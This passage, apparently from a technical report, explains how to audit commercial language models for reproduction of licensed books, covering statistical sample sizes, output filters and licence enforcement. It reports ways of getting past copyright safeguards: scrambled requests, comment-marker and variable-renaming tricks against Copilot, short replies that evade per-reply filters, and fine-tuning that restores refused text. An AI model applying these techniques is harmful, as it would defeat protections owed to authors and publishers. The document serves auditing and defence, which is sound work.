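Hidden reasoning makes the calculation harder too. Before a reasoning model answers, it writes text that the tester may never see. That text can differ between attempts, and might lead to an exact quotation in one and a summary in another. The extraction probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so even a list of the answer's token probabilities would not give it. If GPT-5.4 copies a passage with its reasoning off, the token probabilities from that single answer would show how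 likely the copy was, but the result would apply only to customers who use the model that way.

In a chat app, the provider usually makes all these choices. The app may also behave differently from the API for reasons other than decoding, such as hidden instructions or filters. In an early trial, Ahmed and colleagues extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT web app, but they could not reliably do so through the API. They suggest that their API results may understate what ordinary users could extract. One trial on a public-domain novel is weak evidence for that, but it is a good reason to test both the app and the API.

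### What an audit report must record

Cooper and colleagues divide an extraction test into five parts: the model, the decoding settings, the rule for choosing prompts, the way of scoring the answers, and the rule for deciding when a score shows memorisation. Changing any one of them makes it a different test. For a licence audit, the last part becomes the rule for deciding whether an answer exceeds the limit. An auditor of a commercial system should therefore record at least:

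- The exact version of the model, the date and time of each request, and whether it went through the chat app, the provider's API or a reseller.
- Every decoding setting and its value, including those the tester left alone. If the provider does not disclose a default, the report should give it as unknown. It should also note any setting that the system rejected or ignored.
- The level of reasoning, if the model has one, and whether search was on.
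- The limit on the length of each reply, and whether each answer ended naturally, reached the limit, broke off or became a refusal.
- The full prompts, the rule for choosing starting points in the book, and any words of the book that the tester supplied.
- Every run, including empty replies and combinations of settings that produced nothing.
- The complete answers, the edition used for comparison, and the results for both exact and near-verbatim matches.

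The provider will probably respond to a reported passage by sending the same prompt again. A different answer is weak evidence against the finding. A passage with a 7% extraction probability will fail to appear in about 93 of every 100 reruns, even if the system has not changed. The tester should save the identifier that APIs commonly attach to each answer, because it may allow the provider to find the original exchange in its logs.

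## How many queries an audit needs and what a clean result proves

A system that breaches its limit in 7% of answers will pass a test of ten answers about half the time. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance how many answers to collect, based on how rare a breach the audit should be able to find.

### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose every answer to a prompt has the same probability p of breaching the limit, and the answers do not influence one another. One answer stays within the limit with probability 1 − p, so M answers all stay within it with probability:

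(1 − p)^M

At p = 1%, an auditor who collects 100 answers will see no breach 37% of the time. To bring that chance down to 5%, M has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which comes to 299. Cooper and colleagues calculated the number of answers for rates down to 0.1%, and the same formula gives the row for 0.01%:

| Chance that one answer breaches | Answers for a 50% chance of seeing a breach | For a 95% chance | For a 99.5% chance |
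|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 51 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 52,981 |

A breach that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many answers to find, but raising certainty from 95% to 99.5% takes fewer than twice as many.

The formula does not work if the answers depend on one another. If the system always takes the most probable token, sending the same prompt 3,000 times will produce roughly the same answer each time, so the answers count as only one trial. In a long conversation, each reply builds on the earlier ones, so the auditor should count the whole conversation as one trial.

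### The rule of three

The same formula shows what a clean result means. After n clean answers, the auditor can rule out any value of p that would have produced a breach at least 95% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if n queries produce no breaches, the breach rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. That limit is 1% after 300 clean answers and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

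Doctors have used the rule for decades because they often have to judge treatments that have not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents it to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication, and recommends it for more than 30 patients. For smaller numbers, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of patients and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. One of its examples is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31%. They cannot conclude that the treatment is safe, since the rate could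 still be 28%.

Once an audit finds a breach, the rule of three no longer applies and the auditor needs an exact binomial interval. This is the range of breach rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. One breach in 3,000 answers gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540, so the auditor has proved a breach but knows very little about how often breaches happen.

### Finding a breach and measuring its rate

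Measuring the rate takes far more answers than finding one breach. At a true rate of 0.1%, 3,000 answers will contain three breaches on average, but an auditor could easily see one or six. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its error, would be 58% of the rate itself. To reduce the standard error to a fraction η of the rate, the auditor needs about this many answers:

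M ≈ 1 ÷ (η² × p)

For p = 0.1%, this is 100,000 answers to one prompt about one passage when η = 10%, and ten million when η = 1%. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 7B had about a 1% chance of reproducing almost exactly. After 30 answers, the 95% interval ran from zero to more than 10%, and the estimate stabilised only after thousands of answers.

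A licensor that wants to prove a breach of a fixed limit can avoid the expense of estimating a breach rate. It needs the rate if the dispute is about how much harm the breaches caused or whether a new version of the system is better than the old one.

### Auditing 1,000 books

Suppose a publisher has licensed 1,000 books of 80,000 words each. The auditor marks a starting point every 200 words, which gives 400 in each book and 400,000 in the catalogue. An audit could then consist of:

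- 10 starting points chosen at random from each book, or 10,000 in total
- 3 prompts for each starting point, such as a plain request for the page and two versions that quote the preceding sentence
- 10 answers to each prompt, of up to 400 words

This makes 300,000 answers. If they all ran to full length, they would contain about 160 million tokens and cost $3,200 at an illustrative price of $20 per million, not counting prompts and any hidden reasoning. Measuring a 0.1% rate at a single starting point, with a standard error of a tenth of the rate, would use a third of that budget.

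If none of the 300,000 answers breaches the limit, the rule of three seems to give a rate below 1 in 100,000. That would be correct if every answer were independent evidence about the catalogue, but there are 30 answers from each starting point. Consider two imaginary models that breach the limit equally often, in 1 of every 50,000 answers on average:

- Model A has the same small chance of a breach at every starting point. The audit would expect six breaches and would come back clean only about once in 400 audits.
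- Model B always breaches the limit at 8 of the 400,000 starting points and never does so anywhere else. The audit includes only 2.5% of the starting points, so it would miss all eight about four times in five.

Repeating a query is as informative as trying a new starting point for model A, but adds no information for model B. Real models are more like model B, because they memorise some passages very well and most not at all. The auditor should therefore apply the rule of three to the 10,000 starting points. This gives an upper bound of 0.03%, so the system might still reproduce text from up to 120 starting points in the catalogue.

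Counting repeated answers as independent evidence is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, discusses the problem and quotes a standard correction by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The auditor divides the total number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers from each starting point and ρ measures how alike those answers are. With n = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300,000 answers count as about 19,000 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they count as 10,000. A clean audit contains no breaches from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is ρ = 1.

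Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The library *evalci* (2026) avoids this mistake by resampling whole groups, such as all the answers about one passage, when it estimates uncertainty.

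Repeating a query helps find passages that the system reproduces only some of the time. If a passage appears in 10% of answers, 30 answers have a 96% chance of including it at least once. If it appears in 1%, the chance is only 26%. An auditor who took one answer from each of 300,000 starting points could, after a clean result, claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 for the average request, but would have only a 10% chance of catching any particular passage that appears in 10% of answers. For most audits, I expect many starting points with a modest number of repeats to be the better choice.

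Grouping starting points by book also weakens a clean result. Suppose the auditor saves effort by choosing 100 of the 1,000 books at random and testing 100 starting points in each. That is still 10,000 starting points, but if the model had memorised 28 of the books from cover to cover, the audit would have a 5% chance of missing all of them. Those 28 books would hold 2.8% of the catalogue's text, almost a hundred times the 0.03% that the rule of three seems to allow. Testing a few starting points in every book avoids this problem.

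### Testing some books more than others

Testing every book equally wastes effort, because memorisation varies so much between books. Cooper and colleagues used control books to set a standard for memorisation, and by that standard Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, less than half the share it had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code*. A publisher could give priority to widely copied titles and to those that score highest on an open-weight model, where it can cheaply calculate the probability of each passage. These scores are only a guide, because a different model may have memorised different books.

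Suppose the publisher sorts its catalogue into 50 widely copied books, 250 moderately known ones and 700 obscure ones. The table shows how many starting points the system might still reproduce after a clean audit of 10,000 tests, either spread equally over the books or concentrated on the widely copied ones.

| Group | Starting points in the group | Tested, equal spread | Could remain | Tested, weighted | Could remain |
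|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 widely copied books | 20,000 | 500 | 120 | 5,000 | 12 |
| 250 moderately known books | 100,000 | 2,500 | 120 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 700 obscure books | 280,000 | 7,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 420 |

Weighting gives a much tighter limit where breaches are most likely. But it weakens the guarantee for the whole catalogue, because up to 420 reproducible starting points could remain, and all of them could be in obscure books. An auditor should report each group separately.

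If a weighted audit finds breaches, the auditor also has to undo the weighting before giving an overall rate. If five of the 5,000 starting points in famous books are reproducible, and none of the 5,000 elsewhere are, the raw rate is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. But the famous books hold only a twentieth of the catalogue, so the estimate for all the books is a twentieth of their 0.1% rate, or 0.005%.

### A tester who keeps trying

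So far the auditor has chosen every prompt before seeing any answers. A tester who changes the prompt after each failure and stops at the first success is more likely to find a breach, but cannot turn the result into a general rate. Ahmed and colleagues obtained the opening of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1 on the 5,179th altered request, but this does not show that 1 in 5,179 requests succeeds. Even if each request was an independent random alteration, one success at that point is consistent with a rate anywhere from 1 in 205,000 to 1 in 1,400, and that range applies only to scrambled requests for that passage.

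A failed search is also hard to interpret. If a tester makes up ten thousand prompts along the way and none succeeds, the rule of three does not apply, because the prompts are not a random sample. The result shows only that this tester did not succeed with these ideas.

An audit can both search for breaches and estimate their rate across the catalogue if it keeps the two tests separate. The tester can search freely for a prompt that causes a breach, then send that prompt unchanged another few hundred times to measure how often it works. The rate for the catalogue comes from the main sample, whose prompts and starting points are fixed in advance.

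Selective reporting can also favour the provider. A system that breaches its limit in 0.1% of answers has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 answers. If the provider commissioned 20 such tests, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result, and it could publish only that one. The contract should require the parties to disclose every audit, including abandoned ones.

### False alarms and missed copies

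In an audit of 10,000 starting points, each one could produce a result that looks like memorisation by chance. *evalci* includes two standard corrections for this, which it applies to every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the final report. Holm's method limits the chance of making any false claim. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of the researcher's claims that are false.

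These corrections affect how many negative controls an auditor needs. With 10,000 tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 1 in 200,000. With the control method that Cooper and colleagues use, a p-value that small takes at least 199,999 controls. If 100 of the passages are clearly memorised, the Benjamini–Hochberg method requires a p-value of only 1 in 2,000, which takes 1,999 controls.

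This is mostly unnecessary for a 200-word limit, because false alarms come from faults in the test rather than chance, and the auditor can find them by reading every answer the software flags. By the rule of three, if 3,000 control answers produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%, so 300,000 answers should produce at most about 300 false alarms to check.

Copies that the software misses are a greater danger to a clean result, because nobody reads the answers it does not flag. The auditor can measure how many it misses by testing it on answers that contain known copies, with the small changes that models typically make. If the software catches 90% of them, the highest plausible breach rate after 3,000 clean answers rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. If it catches half, the rate rises to 0.2%.

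Judging "substantially similar" text is much harder. An auditor might use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample of its decisions. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out how to test whether a system's failure rate is below a tolerance when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the acceptable answers, a system exactly at the tolerance α will have this share of its answers flagged:

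α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose an audit tolerates breaches in 1% of answers, and its judge catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. The judge will flag 2.88% of answers from a system that breaches the licence 1% of the time, and 2% from one that never does. To tell these systems apart, the auditor needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If people have checked only 100 acceptable answers, the standard error of that estimate is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.88-point difference between the systems. Reducing the error to 0.2 points would take about 4,900 checked acceptable answers.

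Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty by lowering the share of flagged answers that a system may have and still pass the test. Their example uses a tolerance of 25%. If a licence allows only one breach in a thousand answers, having a person check every flagged answer is probably more practical than correcting for the judge's errors.

### A million requests a day

An upper limit on the breach rate can seem low in an audit but still allow many breaches in a popular product. Suppose a system passes all 3,000 tests and then receives a million similar requests a day. The highest breach rate consistent with the tests is about 0.1%, so there could be up to about 1,000 breaches a day.

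| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Breaches in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

The figure of 1,000 breaches per million requests is an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using the 95% limit as an estimate, because a figure chosen for caution can mislead when people put it into later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian method, which starts from an explicit belief about the rate and updates it with the data. The starting belief matters a good deal when the tests find no breaches. If the auditor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 clean tests give an average estimate of about 333 breaches per million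 requests. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral starting point, gives about 167. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using real prior knowledge, which here could include how widely other websites have copied a book.

Drug regulators have run into the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect that never occurred in the trials look more common than it is.

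The result also applies only to requests similar to the audit's prompts, which ask the system to reproduce a licensed book, and very few customers do that. If 1 request in 10,000 is similar, a million requests a day include 100 such requests, and a 0.1% breach rate among them would produce at most one breach every ten days. The auditor cannot see what customers ask, so only the provider's usage logs could show what share of requests are similar.

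### Forecasting breaches that no test has found

Some researchers have tried to predict rare outputs without collecting millions of answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of producing a forbidden answer even if it has never done so. They found that the highest chance among a set of prompts grows in a regular way as the set gets larger. Their method works as follows:

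1. Calculate the chance of the forbidden output for each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances.
3. Fit a line that relates these chances to how rare such prompts are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest chance among 10,000 or 100,000 prompts.

The line is straight only after a transformation of the probabilities. In effect, the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a long copied passage, and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

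| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a copy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. Their forecast of the highest chance was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the forbidden text. Those forecasts, when made from 1,000 prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20. That is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but too rough to settle a contract dispute.

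The method assumes that customers' requests come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that nobody adapts their requests to the system's replies. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, the forecast can change noticeably with a different sample.

Another problem for a licensor is that it needs the tiny probabilities themselves. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from token probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated them from 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced anything. If every answer in an audit is clean, every estimate is zero and the auditor cannot fit a line. The auditor could try to extrapolate from shorter copies, for instance by using the number of answers with runs of 50 or 100 words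 to predict runs of more than 200. Nobody appears to have validated this for licence limits, and it would fail if a filter acted only on long copies.

The provider is in a much better position than an outside auditor. Licensed text is a known target, so the provider could calculate the probability of each exact passage with a single run of the model and apply the forecast to thousands of prompts. This would miss near-verbatim versions, just as Jones and colleagues' method misses other wordings of the same dangerous instructions.

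Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events in much simpler models. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make a model with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using more than four billion runs, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

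The most accurate approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare token, tests those more often, and then gives each result less weight to correct for the extra testing. An auditor who tests famous books more heavily and then adjusts the overall rate is doing a simple version of this. The other approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to unusual ones.

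Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find a suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while the best method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive one-in-ten events. It was often more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. If underestimates are much worse, as they might be in a safety audit, the internal-activity method's tendency to overestimate can be an advantage.

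These methods don't yet work for a black-box audit of a commercial system. They need access to the model's internals and a precise mathematical description of the inputs, and researchers have tested them on single tokens, not 200-word passages.

### How to word a clean result

The audit of 1,000 books, with equal testing of every book, would support a sentence like this if no answer breached the limit:

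> The audit tested this version of the system with three prompts, sent through the public API at default settings with search off between 2 and 6 March. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 3,000 starting points in these 1,000 books would lead the system, under these conditions, to reproduce more than 200 consecutive words in a tenth or more of its answers.

The figure of 1 in 3,000 comes from the 10,000 starting points, with a small allowance for the 4% chance of missing a passage that appears in a tenth of answers. It assumes that the matching software catches every long copy, so the auditor should raise the figure if tests with known copies show that the software misses some. "With 95% confidence" means that if the true share were higher than 1 in 3,000, an audit like this would find a breach at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the provider is keeping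 its promise.

A clean result does not show that the system never reproduces the books, because the audit did not try other prompts and could easily have missed passages that appear in 1% of answers. It also does not show that the provider complies with the licence, both for that reason and because the audit measured only the 200-word cap. The 5% cap needs its own test, in which the auditor keeps a conversation going and adds up everything the system reproduces.

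If even one answer exceeds the limit, the auditor should first report that answer, the prompt that produced it and the number of attempts, and then give the interval for the breach rate. With one breach among 10,000 starting points, that interval would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

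## How providers enforce a limit and what each method can guarantee

A system can pass an audit because the model never memorised the books or because software stopped it from reciting them. The difference matters to a licensor because a model that never memorised a book will not recite it for anyone, while a filter works only when it is switched on and only against text it recognises. Providers can enforce a limit in several ways, but few of these methods can guarantee a limit as exact as "no more than 200 consecutive words".

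### Removing duplicates before training

Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a provider can search the data for repeated passages and keep one copy of each. A provider that has licensed a biography, for example, could keep the publisher's file and delete the pirated scans.

Complete copies of a work are fairly easy to find in training data, but quotations are harder to find because they sit inside reviews, lecture notes and fan pages that are otherwise original. Even perfect deduplication would not be enough, because a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once in its data, according to Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. A provider could promise to train on no more than one full copy of a book, but that would not limit the model's answers,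 and the licensor cannot inspect the data to check.

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one document can change the weights and adds random noise, so the finished model is provably almost the same as it would be without that document. Ippolito and colleagues call this method the gold standard, but it makes models worse, and in 2022 no leading large model used it.

### Training and instructions to refuse

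Refusal training and hidden instructions leave the memorised text in the weights. That is why scrambled requests could still extract it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and why fine-tuning brought back long passages in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Written instructions to a model may do very little to prevent copying. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested one that includes the words "please do not generate the copyrighted content". Zhang, Yu and colleagues extended that study's tests in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025). They gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles and compared its answers with the next 200. On one set of articles, the longest copied stretch was 542 characters with or without such an instruction. On another, it was 314 characters without the instruction and 575 with it.

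A provider can promise that its system refuses some percentage of a fixed list of requests, and an outsider can check this by sending those requests. But the percentage does not apply to other requests.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular text. Developers might do this by adjusting the weights to make the text's wording less probable.

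Unlearning is a poor fit for a licensed book. Zhang and colleagues point out that it tends to remove facts along with wording, although US copyright generally doesn't protect facts. An AI company that pays $5,000 for a history book presumably wants the model to learn the history. Unlearning makes more sense when a licence ends and the provider has to stop using the book.

Unlearning is also hard to check. The ideal comparison is with a model trained on the same data minus the book, but nobody trains a second large model for that purpose. An unlearned model that no longer recites the text may have lost the passage or only the tendency to produce it. Liu and colleagues studied models trained to refuse, not unlearned ones, but their results are a good reason to repeat the test after fine-tuning.

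### Checking answers against an index

An output filter must quickly check whether the latest words of an answer appear in any protected book. Searching every book after every word would be slow, so the provider prepares an index. For a 200-word limit, a program slides a 201-word window along each book, one word at a time, and records every sequence. An 80,000-word book gives 79,800 sequences, and 1,000 such books give about 80 million. After each new word the model writes, the filter looks up the last 201 words in the index.

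Ippolito and colleagues stored their index as a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program uses several formulas to turn its words into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the index. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses an exact copy of an indexed sequence, but it sometimes flags a sequence that isn't in the index.

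The provider can make false alarms rarer by using more memory. At one false alarm per thousand lookups, the index of 80 million sequences takes about 143 megabytes. But a 400-word answer needs 200 lookups, so 18% of ordinary answers that long would set off the filter. At one per million, the index takes about 290 megabytes and only one such answer in 5,000 would set it off. That is little memory for a company that runs large models. Ippolito and colleagues indexed the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, in 1.6 gigabytes by keeping only ten-token sequences that occurred more than once.

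After a match, the provider can discard the answer and generate another, but this fails if the model gives the text such a high probability that every new answer copies it. Ippolito and colleagues' *MemFree decoding* replaces only the token that would complete the match, so the answer can continue.

If MemFree decoding blocks every copied run of 201 words, it guarantees that no answer contains one. But a model that has memorised a whole book may return to the text after each word the filter forces it to change, and could still reproduce nearly all of it.

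A shorter match length would catch more copying but also block legitimate text. A filter that blocks ten-word runs would also stop proper names, stock phrases and every fair quotation of a sentence, and would still miss some near copies. If a model changes every tenth token, no ten-token run matches, yet the result has five edits in 50 tokens, which Cooper and colleagues still count as near-verbatim. Blocking 50-word runs would be a reasonable compromise for a licensor worried about near copies, but the provider would then be enforcing a much tighter limit than it agreed to.

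### Near copies that pass an exact filter

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues showed that such near copies occur in practice. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had an option to block suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code. The researchers asked it for a well-known routine from the video game *Quake* that calculates an inverse square root. When they gave it the start of the function in its usual form, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a comment marker in front of every line, Copilot wrote the whole routine with the same markers. When they renamed the variables in the prompt, it wrote the routine with French variable names.

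The researchers then used MemFree decoding on other models and found that near copies appeared even without such tricks. Because the filter blocked the exact continuation, the models made spelling mistakes, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and". When the researchers counted near copies in the output of unfiltered models, up to twice as many test passages seemed memorised as when they counted only exact copies. They warn that their measure probably misses some near copies and wrongly counts other passages as near copies.

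Later filters try to close this gap. Zhang and colleagues' *BloomScrub* ignores capital letters, punctuation and spacing. It indexes every sequence of 25 characters and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds the limit, a second model rewrites the answer to reword that quotation, and the filter checks the new version. If a long quotation remains after a set number of rewrites, the system can refuse to answer. With refusal enabled, it never outputs an indexed quotation above the limit, which makes it the closest published method to enforcing a licence cap like HarperCollins's.

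On the two sets of news articles, BloomScrub reduced the longest copied stretch to 54 and 50 characters, compared with 73 and 164 for MemFree decoding. The answers kept almost all their factual content, scoring 47.8% and 27.7% on questions about the facts, compared with 47.9% and 27.7% for the unprotected model. The tests used ordinary openings of articles, not prompts designed to defeat the filter. Filters of this kind do not detect paraphrases, and the guarantee covers only exact matches of at least 25 characters, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing, so a passage with one word in every four misspelled could still get through.

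### Thresholds that providers publish

Three providers describe filters in their public documentation. The thresholds vary a good deal, and none is written for a 200-word licence limit.

| Filter | What it looks for | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, with matching code set to "Block" | Code in public GitHub repositories | About 150 characters |
| Microsoft protected material, news | News articles, copied or substantially similar | More than 200 characters |
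| Microsoft protected material, web content | Pages on webmd.com | More than 200 characters |
| Microsoft protected material, lyrics | Songs | More than 11 words |
| Microsoft protected material, recipes | Anecdotes and creative descriptions, not ingredients | 40 characters or more |
| Google Gemini, recitation stop | "Certain data" | Not published |

Salva, in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, gives Copilot's threshold for a match as 65 or more lexemes, the small units of code such as names and symbols. GitHub now states that it also withholds near matches, but doesn't define them. According to its documentation, the index used to find matches covers all public repositories on GitHub, but the company refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss new code. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

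Microsoft's threshold for news is 200 characters, or about 33 English words, which makes it roughly six times stricter than a 200-word licence limit. But Microsoft lists only recipes, lyrics, news and selected web content as protected text. It does not list books, although one of its examples of the product's uses mentions book excerpts. A publisher whose licence covers a Microsoft product should therefore ask whether Microsoft has added the publisher's titles to an index. Microsoft also warns that its separate filter for code does not cover anything that appeared on GitHub after 6 April 2023.

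Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says that Gemini may stop with the reason "RECITATION" when its output may resemble certain data. It advises developers to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature. This is sensible advice for developers whose ordinary work triggers the filter, but a tester could use it to look for near copies that the filter misses. Google's *FinishReason*, a page for cloud customers, describes the same stop as a response to "unauthorized citations". Neither page says how long a match has to be to trigger the stop.

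A filter on one product does not prove that the provider uses it on another. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that this agent, which writes code on its own in the background, does not support the "Block" setting. Even if a customer has chosen "Block", the agent delivers matching code and highlights it in its log. Microsoft's Azure cloud service has filters for protected text and code on by default, but every customer can turn them off.

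The companies' own legal promises depend on these settings. According to Salva, GitHub will defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's suggestions only if they have chosen "Block" and left the suggestions unmodified. For Azure customers who generate text, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes coverage conditional on keeping the text filter on, telling the model to avoid infringement, running a filter against jailbreaks, testing for reproduced text and keeping a report of the results. Customers can filter asynchronously, so the user may see text before the filter has checked it, but Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags afterwards. A publisher could ask for similar conditions in a licence, including a ban on displaying text before the check is complete.

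### Asking the system to repeat a passage

If a system fails to continue a book, the model may not have memorised it, or a filter may have blocked the text. A tester can try to tell which by pasting in a passage and asking the system to repeat it exactly, since copying from the prompt requires no memory of the book. If the system repeats other passages of the same length but not this one, something in the system probably recognises it.

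The test works as follows:

1. Choose a passage of about 300 words from a licensed book and turn off search. Choose a control passage of the same length and style from an unpublished manuscript.
2. Ask the system to repeat each one exactly, several times. A tester with API access should set the length limit high enough for the whole passage.
3. If the system repeats the control but breaks off the book passage, try 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words of the same text to find the length at which the filter acts.
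4. Change one word in every 20 and try again, to see whether the filter catches near copies.
5. Ask the system to continue the book from its opening, without pasting in the passage itself, and compare the results.

| Repeats the pasted passage | Continues the book from its opening | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has memorised the text and no filter blocks it |
| Yes | No | The model has not memorised the text, refuses the request, or has a filter that ignores pasted text |
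| No | Yes | The filter misses this copy, perhaps because of small changes |
| No | No | Something blocks the text, and the model may or may not have memorised it |

The tester supplied the repeated passage, so its words are not evidence of a breach. A polite refusal at the start of a reply suggests refusal training, while a reply that stops abruptly partway through the passage suggests a filter. Some APIs make the cause easier to identify. Gemini's, for example, returns the reason for the stop.

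The main weakness of asking a system to repeat a pasted passage is that the provider may deliberately exempt text that the user supplied. This would be reasonable, because an author who asks for help with her own chapter needs the system to quote it. A system with this exemption would repeat the passage even though its filter would block the same words coming from memory, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had no filter.

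Gemini does not seem to exempt all supplied text. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a website owner, Halas, reported recitation stops when he used Gemini to translate or modify his own pages. Every source Gemini cited was a link to his own site. The reply on Google's forum was that nobody can bypass the behaviour, though a higher temperature might help. In June 2026, a developer, Daniel, who was getting the same stops on legal documents, asked on the forum whether pasting large parts of a document into the prompt makes them more likely. These two user reports are not a controlled test, but they suggest that the repeat-back test would work on Gemini.

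GitHub suggests that users check Copilot's matching by asking for some commonly used code and looking in the log for a match. A licensor could negotiate a better test, in which it writes a 300-word passage that appears nowhere else and the provider adds it to the filter's index but not to the training data. The tester then pastes in this passage and an ordinary one and asks the system to repeat each. If it repeats only the ordinary one, a filter is working on that product that day. The provider could index the invented passage but fail to index the licensed books, so the tester should paste in passages from those books too. Only the provider can prove that the filter also ran on other customers' answers.

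### Limits on answers, sessions and users

A 200-word limit on each answer is easy to enforce because the filter needs to store only the last 200 words. The limit becomes weak if the filter resets with every reply. Ahmed and colleagues found that keeping replies short was important for evading output filters, and a 200-word filter that reset each time would not have blocked Claude's replies of roughly 190 words. A provider can fix this by including the end of the previous reply in the check.

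To enforce a 5% cap on each session, the system has to record which words of each licensed book the user has already received. One bit for each word is enough, so an 80,000-word book needs 10 kilobytes. The system adds up the marked words after each reply and blocks further quotation from that book at 4,000. A Bloom filter shows only whether a sequence is in the index, so the provider needs a second index that records which book each sequence comes from and where it appears.

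Counting reproduced text across a whole conversation is easy in a chat app, where the provider stores the conversation. It is harder in an API, where a customer's software could leave out the earlier replies and restart the count from zero. Counting by account would prevent this, but the provider would have to keep a record for every customer.

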